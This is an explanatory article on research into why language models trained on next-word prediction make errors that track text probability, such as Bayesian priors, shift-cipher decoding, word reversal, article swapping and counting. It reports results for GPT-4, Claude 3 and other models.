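# Non-human error patterns in language models trained to predict text

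## How next-word prediction could shape a model's mistakes

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text to follow the text they are given. Their mistakes are often on items that look no harder to a person than the ones they get right. For example, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the hidden text was a likely sentence but 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the same letter-by-letter rule decodes both.

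Psychologists measure an item's human difficulty by how often people get it wrong or how long they spend on it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists reaction times and error patterns among the usual evidence for how a mind works, and suggests studying models in similar ways. A model has a non-human error pattern when human difficulty does not predict which items it gets wrong. Confirming such a pattern requires data from people, which the cipher study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), did not collect. That study offers a theory of where a model's mistakes should occur, and most later work on the question starts from it.

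### From text to answers

A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "I wrote a", a good model gives "letter" and "book" high probabilities and "waffle" a low one.

The model gets these probabilities from training on next-word prediction, also called autoregression. Its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers, start out random. The training program feeds the model passages, mostly from the Internet, and at each position compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows. The program then adjusts the parameters so that the same input would give that word a slightly higher probability next time.

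A trained model answers a question by continuing the text that contains it. The model computes probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature affects which token it picks. At temperature zero, which McCoy and colleagues used throughout, the model always picks the most probable token. Internet text includes summaries, sums, translations and program code, so a model that predicts such text well gains some ability to summarise, add, translate and program. After learning to predict text, most chat models go through a second training phase, instruction tuning, which shifts their answers towards what people want.

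### Explaining a system by its training problem

Researchers know little about what a large model's parameters do, but they know its training objective exactly because people wrote it. Ku and colleagues argue that this makes the objective a good place to start. They borrow from the neuroscientist David Marr, who described three levels for explaining any system that processes information. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the steps and representations that approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns the neurons or circuits that carry them out.

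McCoy and colleagues work at the computational level and call their method the teleological approach, after the Greek word for goal. Biologists reason this way about animals. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer version of the study, gives the example of Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds a year and finds them months later. The nutcracker does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on hidden food. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have guessed this result.

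By the same reasoning, a system should have trouble when it does a job other than the one that shaped it. The human spine evolved in four-legged ancestors, and upright walking strains it, which helps to explain why back pain is so common. Next-word prediction shaped language models, but people now use them to decode, count and sort. McCoy and colleagues looked for errors that this mismatch might cause.

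Explaining traits by their function has a mixed record in biology, and the authors do not expect their functional explanation to cover every property of a model. They also leave instruction tuning out of the analysis because they conjecture that this much shorter phase of training affects the model less. That assumption was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it is less clearly so for reasoning models, whose developers add further training, usually by reinforcement learning, on working through problems in steps.

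### Three kinds of probability

The theory concerns deterministic tasks, in which a fixed rule gives exactly one correct answer. Three quantities should affect a model's accuracy on these tasks, although none of them affects which answer is correct.

- Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. Someone counting the chairs in a hall may arrive at 30 or at 29, and people write 30 far more often.
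- Input probability is how likely the text given to the model is. A request for a film star's birthday contains a name that appears all over the Internet, while the same request about a county councillor contains a name that hardly appears at all.
- Task probability is how often the training text illustrates the task. Web pages contain a great many lists in alphabetical order and very few in reverse alphabetical order.

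Developers rarely publish their training text, so outsiders estimate these quantities indirectly. McCoy and colleagues used GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to estimate the probability of a sentence, and searched public collections of web text to estimate how common several of the tasks are.

### Why probability leaks into tasks with one right answer

The argument starts from what a model has to do, which is to find the most probable output for a given input. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, rewrites the quantity to maximise:

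P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

P(input) is the same for every possible output, so it does not affect their ranking. The best output is the one with the highest P(input | output) × P(output).

P(input | output) is the likelihood, the probability of the question given a candidate answer. It measures how well the candidate fits the question. P(output) is the prior, the probability of the candidate as text without considering the question. This is the same as output probability.

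On a deterministic task, the likelihood alone should determine the answer. For example, a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet turns a given message into exactly one coded text. The likelihood is therefore above zero for the correct message and zero for every other, and multiplying zero by any prior still gives zero. But a model has only an estimate of the likelihood, learned from examples, and the estimate will rarely be perfect. Some wrong answers end up with a likelihood slightly above zero, and the prior can then influence which answer the model gives.

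An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the coded message reads "The cat sat on the mast", and the only rival in play is "The cat sat on the mat", which is 20 times likelier as text. Setting the prior of the correct answer at 1 and that of the rival at 20 gives these results:

| Likelihood of "mast" (correct) | Likelihood of "mat" (rival) | Likelihood × prior, correct and rival | Share of probability for the correct answer |
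|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 and 2.0 | 23% |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 75% |

In the middle row, the model's estimate favours the correct answer six to one, but the rival is still more probable overall because the prior favours it twenty to one. In the bottom row, the estimate favours the correct answer sixty to one, which is enough to make it the more probable answer. The correct answer is more probable whenever the estimate favours it by a larger ratio than the prior favours the rival. At temperature zero, a model would write "mat" every time in the middle row's case and "mast" every time in the bottom row's.

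### Three predictions

Because language models are trained to predict the next word, they should do better when the correct answer is probable text, and their wrong answers should tend to be probable text too.

The predictions about tasks and inputs are based on when the estimate of the likelihood will be especially noisy. Rare tasks are one such case. A model that has seen few examples of a task has had little chance to learn which outputs go with which inputs, so it assigns more likelihood to wrong answers, and the prior has more influence on its answer. In the extreme case, the estimated likelihood is nearly the same for every candidate, and the model in effect draws its answer from the prior.

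A rare input can have the same result. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with the words "time" and "emit", which use the same four letters. Training text with examples of ciphers will have contained the coded form of "time" more often than that of "emit", so a model may convert "time" more reliably.

The authors did not expect the three effects to be equally common. Output probability should matter whenever a model is at all uncertain about the answer, and neural networks, such as language models, rarely assign a probability of exactly one to anything. Input probability should matter only when the model must have learned something about that particular input. For example, a model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it must have learned the date. For many other tasks, a network can handle new inputs if they resemble ones it has seen in training.

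A rare task is more demanding for a model than a rare input because the model has to carry over a whole procedure, and how well it does so depends on its inductive bias. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, define inductive biases as the factors that determine how a learner generalises beyond its experience. For example, two learners might see only messages with every letter moved 13 places. If one learns the rule "move each letter back by the stated number" and the other learns a table of 26 letter pairs, both can decode the messages they have seen, but only the first can decode a shift of 12. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are better than language models at using such general rules, because people can draw on working memory and explicit reasoning. This is one of the parts of the theory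 that most needs human data.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes inductive biases in Bayesian terms as assumptions about the function to be learned, made before any observation. These assumptions are also a prior, but over the rules that would fit the training data, and they influence which rule the learner ends up with. The prior in the cipher argument is over pieces of text, and the model acquires it from training.

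### Does a model actually do this calculation?

McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a model has to solve, and expect the model to behave much like a system that multiplies a likelihood by a prior. They expect this whether or not the model does that multiplication internally, and they do not claim that it does. *Bayes in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, takes the same position more generally, arguing that neural networks and Bayesian models belong to different levels of analysis and complement each other.

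Later work gives some reason to think that the two ingredients exist separately inside at least one model. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) examined a small version of Llama 3, a Meta model whose parameters are public. Two of the paper's four authors also wrote the original study. In one case the model correctly decoded a word letter by letter as i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then wrote the answer as "infield". The correct word begins with the token "inf", and the model produced the more probable token "in" and continued from there.

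Zhang and colleagues measured the prior by having the model guess the decoded word before it received any coded text. They then converted the model's internal state at each of its 32 layers into scores for candidate words and compared the ranking with those guesses. Most layers tracked the prior on every question or on none, which fits the idea that the model handles the prior only in some layers.

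They also tried to weaken its influence. Adding the words "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the question raised accuracy from 11.5% to 49.2% at counting letters and from 12.8% to 46.3% at forming acronyms. The added words carry no information about the answer, so the model must already have had much of what it needed to answer correctly. On the cipher, a similar instruction raised accuracy only from 31.9% to 34.5%. Retraining a single layer helped far more. When tested on answers absent from the retraining examples, the model scored above 99% on the cipher and acronyms and 72.3% on counting.

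The researchers conclude that the model holds the information for a correct answer but that the prior steers it away from that answer. The evidence for this is good but indirect. Retraining also improved results, though by less, on tasks where the prior should hardly matter, such as multiplying three-digit numbers, so part of the improvement may come simply from practice. When the researchers instead trained a simple read-out on the model's internal states, its accuracy fell to 0% on answers it had not seen in training. These results all come from one model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

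McCoy and colleagues say that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any system that learns statistically would probably be sensitive to task probability. They focus on next-word prediction because current models use it. An experiment that finds these effects therefore supports the broader account that the statistics of text shape the errors, but it doesn't show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause.

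### A claim about what is harder, and how to test it

Each prediction is that X is harder than Y for LLMs, not that LLMs cannot do X. Such a comparison is fair as long as both conditions get the same treatment, so the study mostly uses direct answering, where the model replies without writing out intermediate steps. The authors knew that other ways of asking would raise the scores.

Because the claim is comparative, a newer model with higher scores does not refute it. McCoy and colleagues count any setting that produces the predicted gap as support, even if the model gets everything right in other settings. But the claim does not specify how large the gap is or in how many settings it persists, which someone deciding whether to rely on a model would want to know. The gap also cannot be seen when scores in both conditions are near 0% or 100%, so McCoy and colleagues picked tasks on which the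 models of the time made a fair number of errors.

Several of the tests need sentences that differ in probability but are otherwise similar. McCoy and colleagues built three sets of 100 sentences. For the high-probability set, they downloaded 50 recent articles from Global Voices, an online news service, in June 2023. They used GPT-2 to rank the sentences by the most surprising token in each, and took the least surprising ones. They excluded sentences with grammatical errors, violent or sexual content, or any names except the most common. One sentence in the set is "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"

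For the medium-probability set, the researchers replaced words in these same sentences with improbable ones of the same length. RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, generated the substitutes, and the procedure accepted only those in a narrow range of probability, unlikely in that spot but not so unlikely as to break the grammar. The researchers then chose by hand, usually from 20 versions of each sentence, the least probable one that was still grammatical. The bridge sentence became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the low-probability set, they kept the first and last words of these altered sentences and shuffled the rest, which gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

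The matching worked well. In all three sets, the sentences used for the cipher average 98.7 characters and 19.7 tokens, and their coded forms are about equally improbable. But the average log probabilities of the plain sentences are −58.4, −86.3 and −144.5. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical news sentence is about a trillion times more likely than its version with substituted words. The same sentences can be used to test both input and output probability, because each is the input when a model encodes and the output when it decodes.

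Shuffling a sentence destroys its grammar and meaning as well as changing its probability. People also find improbable sentences harder to read, and they might well make more mistakes when copying out a decoded message that is scrambled. The comparison between the news sentences and the grammatical ones with substituted words is therefore cleaner.

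## Decoding shift ciphers by direct answering

A shift cipher hides a message by moving every letter the same number of places forward in the alphabet. To read the message, you move each letter back by that number. With a shift of 3, the coded word "bdfkw" becomes "yacht". Moving back three places turns d into a, f into c, k into h and w into t. For b, the count passes a and continues from the end of the alphabet, through z to y.

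This procedure is the same whatever the message says. Someone who can decode "yacht" can also decode a surname or a string of nonsense, and a different shift only changes how far they count. McCoy and colleagues chose ciphers partly for this reason. If a person decoded one message correctly, most observers would assume that they knew the rule and could decode any other message about equally well.

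People would naturally find larger shifts harder, since counting back 13 places takes longer than counting back two and gives them more chances to make a mistake. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), a later study of the same ciphers, uses shift size as its measure of complexity because a larger shift needs more intermediate steps. McCoy and colleagues are less sure that shifts differ in difficulty, since every shift requires the same two abilities, counting and moving along the alphabet. If there is a difference, they expect small shifts to be easier.

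A person can also save steps by counting in the shorter direction. Moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one, so no shift needs more than 13 steps, and a shift of 13 needs the most. Someone who writes out two alphabets, one under the other, can read off any shift with the same effort. Nobody in these studies timed or scored people, so these comparisons are inferred from the task. But with any of these methods, a shift of 2 should be about as easy as a shift of 1 or 3, and a shift of 13 should not be easier than a shift of 2.

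### The experiment

McCoy and colleagues tested five models that were prominent in 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, Llama 3 from Meta, and Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google. Newer models have since replaced them, so the scores below are a historical record.

Each request explained the cipher, named the shift and gave one example, the phrase "Stay here!" with its coded form ("Fgnl urer!" for a shift of 13). The example also showed that capitals stay capitals and punctuation does not change. The request then gave a new coded message and asked for the original. The models answered directly, at temperature zero.

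Apart from any quotation marks around it, the model's answer had to match the original exactly, so one wrong letter in a sentence of about 99 characters counted as a failure.

The researchers analysed the results with logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of a correct answer. The factors included the probabilities and lengths of the input and output. If output probability still has an effect when the regression accounts for the other factors, differences in length are unlikely to explain it.

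### Likely and unlikely sentences

The scores of 51% and 13% mentioned earlier are GPT-4's results on the news sentences and the shuffled ones with a shift of 13. With 100 sentences in each set, the standard errors are about 5 and 3 percentage points, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a 38-point gap. The effect of output probability was also statistically significant for GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Gemini 1.0 decoded no sentences in any of the three sets, so its results don't test the prediction.

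Scoring whole sentences makes the gap look larger than scoring word by word would. The original sentences average about 20 tokens, so if GPT-4 got each token right or wrong independently, a score of 51% would correspond to about 97% accuracy per token, and a score of 13% to about 90%. This is only a rough estimate, because one mistake often leads to another. It suggests GPT-4 decoded most of each sentence correctly even in the hardest set, but made about three times as many mistakes there.

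An ordinary test of the cipher would probably have missed this effect, because the obvious way to build one is to encode many sentences from real text, and nearly all of those are fairly probable. A developer who tested GPT-4 this way might have measured an accuracy near 51% and had no reason to suspect that the model did much worse on unusual messages.

The researchers also tested the reverse task, encoding plain English. The input varies in probability, while the correct output is always gibberish. McCoy and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of the news sentences and 11% of the shuffled ones, a smaller effect than in decoding and barely significant. GPT-3.5 encoded almost nothing correctly and showed no significant difference. Input probability did have a significant effect on both models when the researchers counted the single-character edits separating each answer from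 the correct one. This fits their expectation that input probability matters, but less than output probability.

The alphabet has 26 letters, so shifting 13 places forward or back gives the same result, and encoding and decoding are the same operation. Yet GPT-4 scored 51% when decoding into news sentences and 21% when encoding those sentences. Output probability could explain the drop, but so could length alone. The coded sentences average 46 tokens, and at 97% accuracy per token a model would get all 46 right only about a quarter of the time. The comparison between the sets of plain sentences avoids this problem because they have the same average length.

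### Twenty-five shifts

The second test kept the sentences fixed and varied the shift. The researchers encoded the same 100 news sentences with every shift from 1 to 25 and always told the model which one they had used. The results for the two OpenAI models were:

| Shift | Where it appears in web text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explanations of how ciphers work | 0% | 82% |
| 2 | Rarely used | 0% | 2% |
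| 3 | Explanations of Caesar's cipher | 0% | 76% |
| 13 | Online forums | 21% | 51% |
| Each of the other 21 | Rarely used | 0% | Under 3% |

The size of the shift does not explain this pattern. GPT-4 could usually move letters back one or three places but almost never two. It also scored under 3% on a shift of 25, although decoding that shift only requires moving each letter forward one place. GPT-3.5 scored above zero only on a shift of 13, which takes a person the most counting.

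How often people write about each shift explains it much better. McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a large public collection of web text, and found that 1, 3 and 13 were the three most common shifts. A shift of 1 is the simplest for explaining the idea. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and many writers on codes have followed him. People on Internet forums conventionally use a shift of 13, known as rot-13 (short for "rotate by 13"), to post puzzle hints and plot spoilers that nobody will read by accident. It was by far the most common of the three, about 60 times as common as a shift of 2 and over 100 times as common as a shift of 12.

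These counts are approximate and took a lot of manual work. The researchers searched for phrases such as "Caesar cipher", "rot-13" and "the next letter in the alphabet", and read the results. They discarded passages about a gene called ROT2 and about a scheme for encoding numbers that is also called rot-5. They also tried searching for the coded forms of common words, but too many of these had other meanings. For example, with a shift of 25, "stop" becomes "rsno", which also appears in C4 as an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

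Using the counts to explain the models' scores assumes that C4 resembles the models' training text, and that the shifts people mention most are also the ones they give the most examples of. The second assumption is needed because the search counted passages that discussed a shift even if they contained no coded text, but a model probably learns to decode mainly from examples.

The match may be imperfect because one of these assumptions is wrong. GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, even though 13 was much more common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents from C4, since shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in explanatory writing and 13 mostly on forums. The size of the shift could also matter, since GPT-4 scored 82% on shifts of 1, 76% on 3 and 51% on 13. Three scores from one model are too few to separate these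 explanations, and GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, succeeding only on 13.

The researchers confirmed the main result by comparing shifts of 13 and 12, which differ by one step of counting. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all decoded significantly better with a shift of 13, the more common of the two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 also encoded significantly better with it, while GPT-3.5 scored close to zero on encoding with both shifts.

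Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, though its accuracy still rose at 13. Its results show that a model trained largely on next-word prediction need not fail on nearly every rare shift, as GPT-4 did. McCoy and colleagues take Claude 3's success as a sign that it had learned a more general way of decoding. It is also possible that Anthropic's training text included more examples of those shifts, which would make the results another effect of task probability. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

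Llama 3 scored near zero at every shift, with a small rise at 13. Gemini 1.0 had no such rise. Because both models scored so low, their results add little support to the theory and no real evidence against it. Most of the evidence on shifts therefore comes from three other models, two of them from the same company.

### What the wrong answers look like

Accuracy scores show which messages a model gets wrong. The wrong answers give some idea of why, because the theory predicts different mistakes depending on how well the model has learned the task.

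McCoy and colleagues designed one set of sentences to test for a specific mistake. They changed one word by hand in each of the news sentences, keeping the sentence grammatical but making the word unlikely. The new word was at most two single-letter edits away from the original. If the prior influences the answer, a model should tend to produce a regularised answer, one that restores the original, more probable word.

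With a shift of 13, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave the regularised version more often than the correct one, whether the researchers counted whole sentences or only the altered word. Names that "were chanted for security reasons" came back as "changed", a bridge "of their owl" as one "of their own", a plan to collaborate with "otters" as one to collaborate with "others", and a "beige responsibility" as a "big" one.

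Errors like these suggest that the model's estimate of the likelihood was good enough to rule out almost every sentence except the correct one and a few close variants. The prior then determined which of these the model produced, as in the earlier example of "mat" and "mast".

The errors are also not simple slips in counting along the alphabet. In one case, GPT-4 wrote "moment" when the correct word was "monument". Replacing the coded word's eight letters one at a time would give eight letters, but "moment" has six.

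However, a person who has decoded "chan" in a sentence about security could also easily guess "changed" and move on. Without human data, it is hard to say how far regularised answers are a non-human error. McCoy and colleagues also note that the tendency is sometimes useful, such as when the text contains a typo. They cite work by McKenzie and colleagues in which models that had to repeat a sentence containing a typo often corrected it. The cipher results go further because the altered sentences contained no mistake to correct.

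Output probability makes some mistakes more likely than others, but it does not determine every mistake. For example, GPT-4 turned a question about the "independent filmmaking scene in Indonesia" into one about the "impending filmmaking scene in Indianapolis". The wrong words resemble the right ones, but the new sentence is hardly more natural.

On the rare shifts, GPT-4's answers had much less to do with the message. The average answer was 3.4 single-character edits away from the correct sentence with a shift of 13, and 68.4 edits away with a shift of 10. Many of the answers on rare shifts were well-known sayings or quotations. For a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a newspaper, GPT-4 answered "To be or not to be, that is the question", followed by more of the speech. Another answer began "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and added a sheep in the background.

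This is the theory's extreme case, in which the prior alone determines the answer. Famous quotations have a high prior because they appear on so many web pages.

Some answers fall between these extremes and preserve part of the message. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." The commas and the apostrophe are in the right places, and all but one of the words have the right number of letters. The model evidently picked up this pattern and some of the letters, then filled in words that fit. So a low score on a rare shift does not always mean that the model ignored the coded text.

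GPT-4 also made a mistake that output probability cannot explain. With a shift of 2, it sometimes wrote about codes when the message had nothing to do with them. For example, it changed "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" to "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision", so the prior favours the correct answer here.

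McCoy and colleagues attribute this mistake to the instructions, which contain words such as "cipher" and "decode". Ordinary text that contains these words is likely to continue discussing codes, and a model trained to continue text has learned that association. A person would normally treat the instructions and the message separately. The mistake supports the broader view that the statistics of text shape a model's errors, but because it comes from the wording of the request, multiplying a likelihood by the overall probability of the answer does not capture it.

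### Could tokens be the real problem?

An obvious alternative explanation for all these failures is that models process text as tokens rather than letters. A common word such as "stay" can be a single token, and nothing in the token itself indicates that the word contains an s or a t. If a model cannot identify the letters in its tokens, it lacks the information it needs to shift them.

McCoy and colleagues checked this with a spelling test. They randomly chose 1,000 lowercase words, each a single token for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked the models to list the letters of each word in order with spaces between them. The spaces force the model to break the token apart.

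GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of the words correctly. Its one error was to spell "backend" as "beckend". GPT-3.5 scored 98.1% under strict marking, but 17 of its 19 errors were hyphens in place of spaces. Accepting those answers raised its score to 99.8%. In the 2024 version of the study, the researchers gave all five models a spelling test and concluded that all of them could spell their tokens well.

This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that models have no information about letters. Similarly, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 could spell but could hardly decode anything, so their failures must have had a cause other than an inability to spell.

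The comparisons between conditions are better evidence against the objection than the spelling test. Coded text is gibberish whatever the shift, and there is no clear reason why tokens should hide the letters when the shift is 2 but not when it is 3. Yet GPT-4 scored 2% with a shift of 2 and 76% with a shift of 3. Similarly, the coded versions of the likely and unlikely sentences both average 46 to 47 tokens. If tokens were the whole problem, accuracy should have fallen about equally on both sets.

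Tokenization could still partly explain why the scores were low overall. The spelling test used whole English words, but a coded message is split into short nonsense fragments, averaging about two characters per token. The test did not measure whether the models could spell those fragments.

The spelling test also covered only one of the steps in decoding. To answer directly, a model has to identify the letters in a fragment, shift each one and combine the results into the tokens of an English word without writing anything down. In the spelling test, the models could write out every letter and never had to turn letters back into a word. That last step can fail by itself, as Zhang and colleagues found with "infidel" and "infield".

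## Reversing, rearranging and counting words

To decode a cipher, a model has to take words apart and put new ones together. Reversing a list of words leaves each word whole, so trouble with the letters inside tokens should matter much less. McCoy and colleagues used list reversal, article swapping and word counting to test whether output probability also affects accuracy outside ciphers.

### Reversing a sentence

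The researchers took the three sets of 100 sentences they had used for the cipher, reversed the word order of each sentence, and asked the models to restore the original order. Punctuation stayed attached to its word. A person can do this by copying the words from last to first, without needing to understand them.

GPT-4 restored 97% of the news sentences but only 53% of the shuffled ones, which have the same average length. Output probability had a statistically significant effect in all five models.

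McCoy and colleagues give an example from the shuffled set:

- Input: "paintings. the with pleased he totally was not True,"
- Correct answer: "True, not was totally he pleased with the paintings."
- GPT-4's answer: "True, not was he totally pleased with the paintings."

GPT-4 wrote "he totally" instead of the correct "totally he". This error makes the sentence slightly more like English, as the theory predicts. But the input also has the two words in that order, so GPT-4 may have failed to reverse them. We can't tell from one example which explanation is right.

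A model can also get an ordinary sentence right without reversing anything, by putting the words in their most natural order. That shortcut gives the wrong answer on a shuffled sentence. Because the prior raises the 97% score as well as lowering the 53% score, the 97% may overstate how well GPT-4 could reverse a list. The 53% is probably closer to its real ability.

### Swapping articles

In the second task, the model had to swap every "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. For example, "boarded train the" becomes "boarded the train". GPT-4 scored 83% when the correct answer was a news sentence and 2% when it was a shuffled one, the widest gap in any of these experiments.

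GPT-4's mistakes on this task are easier to interpret. One input was "Hal distributed props the across park the and he takes more in." Swapping each article with the word before it gives "Hal distributed the props across the park and he takes more in." GPT-4 made both swaps correctly, but it also changed "takes more in" to "takes in more", which is more usual English. The rule did not require this change, because that part of the sentence contains no article.

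GPT-4 made many more changes when given a shuffled version of the same sentence. The correct answer was "Hal more the he props the and across distributed takes park in." GPT-4 wrote "Hal takes the more props and distributed them across the park in." It moved most of the words and added "them", which was not in the input.

However, the input and the output in this task are nearly the same text, so an unlikely answer always comes with an unlikely question. The regression could not separate the two. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran four versions of the task with the news sentences, changing the direction of the swap and whether the ungrammatical text was the input or the answer:

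| Swap each article with | Correct answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word before it | Normal sentence | 65% | 83% |
| The word before it | Ungrammatical | 1% | 5% |
| The word after it | Normal sentence | 32% | 62% |
| The word after it | Ungrammatical | 23% | 57% |

Both models were more accurate when the answer was a normal sentence, whether the article was swapped with the word before it or the word after it. McCoy and colleagues conclude that output probability is the main cause of this gap. But when the article was swapped with the word after it, GPT-4 was only 5 points more accurate on normal sentences, which could easily be chance with 100 sentences per version. The researchers also note that ungrammatical text like "even a for moment" seemed harder for the models than text like "even for moment a", whether it was the input or the answer. So the input probably matters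 too.

Output probability has a smaller effect on some tasks. When asked to form a word from the first letters of seven other words, GPT-4 scored 76% when the result was common and 67% when it was rare. Claude 3 showed no significant effect on that task.

### Unlikely answers and unlikely questions

Reversal allows a cleaner comparison because the researchers could run the task in the other direction. When a model reverses a plain English sentence, the input may be likely or unlikely, but the correct answer is a backwards string of words either way. In this setup, input probability had no significant effect on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. It had little or no effect across most of the tasks and models in the 2024 version of the study.

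This result supports the theory of McCoy and colleagues, who expected the input to matter less than the output. If models simply handled strange text badly, strange questions should cause about as much trouble as strange answers. Reversing a list also requires no knowledge of the particular words in it.

They also compared the two directions on the news sentences alone. GPT-4 scored 97% when the answer was the normal sentence and 86% when it was the backwards one. GPT-3.5 scored 74% and 46%. Length does not complicate this comparison as it did with the cipher, because both directions use the same words.

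The evidence against an input effect is weaker than the evidence for an output effect. With 100 sentences in each set and accuracies near 86%, the experiment could miss a difference of less than about 10 points. It can rule out an input effect as large as the 44-point output effect, but not a small one.

Input probability can greatly affect accuracy in arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave models a few worked examples and then asked them to do sums and convert units. The models were more accurate when the terms in the question were common in their training text. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the least common tenth.

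These models were small by today's standards, but they were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Razeghi and colleagues could therefore count terms in the actual training text, while McCoy and colleagues had to use a substitute. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that frequency caused the difference.

One explanation is that the models had partly memorised sums instead of learning a general method. McCoy and colleagues suspect something similar wherever the probability of the input affects accuracy.

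### Counting to a hundred

In the counting task, the output probability of an answer is how often that number appears in text. McCoy and colleagues gave the models lists of 1 to 100 words, 30 lists of each length, and asked how many words each list contained. No word appeared twice in a list. The researchers estimated how common each number is from the first billion words of C4.

Accuracy often rose sharply at multiples of ten. The theory explains this with the same multiplication of likelihood by prior. Suppose a model given a list of 29 words assigns a likelihood of 0.3 to 29 and 0.2 to 30, and that 30 is three times as common in text. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.3 for 29 and 0.6 for 30, so the model answers 30. In a real example that involved counting letters instead of words, GPT-4 answered 30 for both a string of 30 letters and a string of 29.

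The peaks therefore don't show that the model counts better when there are 30 items. A system that rounded every list's length to the nearest ten would score 100% on multiples of ten and zero on everything else, even though it couldn't count exactly.

Frequency is hard to separate from size, because people write small numbers like 3 more often than larger ones like 73. Long lists could also be harder for reasons unrelated to how common the number is. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that length strongly affected accuracy on tasks such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models did well on short strings, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length. It fell faster than it would have if each step had the same independent chance of error. The collapse came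 at about 7 to 344 steps, depending on the model and the task.

McCoy and colleagues compared the two explanations using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, with 1 as a perfect match. They ranked the numbers from 1 to 100 by accuracy, by frequency and by size. Ignoring the sign, the correlations were:

| Model and items counted | Accuracy and frequency | Accuracy and size |
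|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, words | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4, words | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3, words | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5, characters | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4, characters | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Frequency predicted accuracy better than size did in every row, though only slightly for GPT-3.5 counting characters. Llama 3 was the only one of the five models whose accuracy at counting words did not correlate more strongly with frequency than with size.

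A second test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is more convincing because it holds size nearly constant. The researchers found twelve numbers that are at least twice as common as each of the two numbers on either side: 20, 30, 40, 45, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90, 95 and 100. They compared accuracy on these with accuracy on their neighbours, such as 28, 29, 31 and 32 for 30. The neighbours' average equals the common number, so lists of both kinds have the same average length. Both models did much better on the common numbers.

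This rules out length as the explanation for the peaks, but it can't separate frequency from roundness, because all twelve are multiples of five. A model might have learned that people give round numbers when unsure of a count, which is a more specific habit than favouring common numbers. Either way, the model would have learned the bias from text.

Input probability again had little effect. GPT-4 was slightly better at counting common words than rare ones, while GPT-3.5 was slightly better at counting rare ones. The only sizeable difference was that GPT-3.5 counted letters better than emojis.

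### Newer tests of counting

Two studies from 2026 suggest that number frequency explains only some counting errors. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items to seven publicly downloadable models, all more than a year old at the time.

The models miscounted in different ways, whereas they should have made similar mistakes if they had mainly learned which numbers are common in web text. Several models in Alibaba's Qwen family and a large version of Google's Gemma tended to answer with an even number when the correct count was odd. A version of Llama nearly always counted too low when it was wrong. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave a few mid-sized numbers too often. One Qwen model correctly counted all 20 of its lists of ten common words but only one of its 20 lists of eleven.

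OLMo's training text is public, so Ait Hou and colleagues could count how often each number occurs in a sample of it. Frequency correlated with accuracy at 0.66 across all list lengths, but at −0.12 for lists of eight or more items. The overall correlation thus seems to come mostly from the short lists, which are easy to count and also have common numbers as answers, so the effects of frequency and size are again hard to separate. But lists of 8 to 15 items provide only eight numbers to compare, and 10 is the only multiple of ten among them. The result casts doubt on frequency as a general explanation but does not contradict the peaks at 20, 30 and 40.

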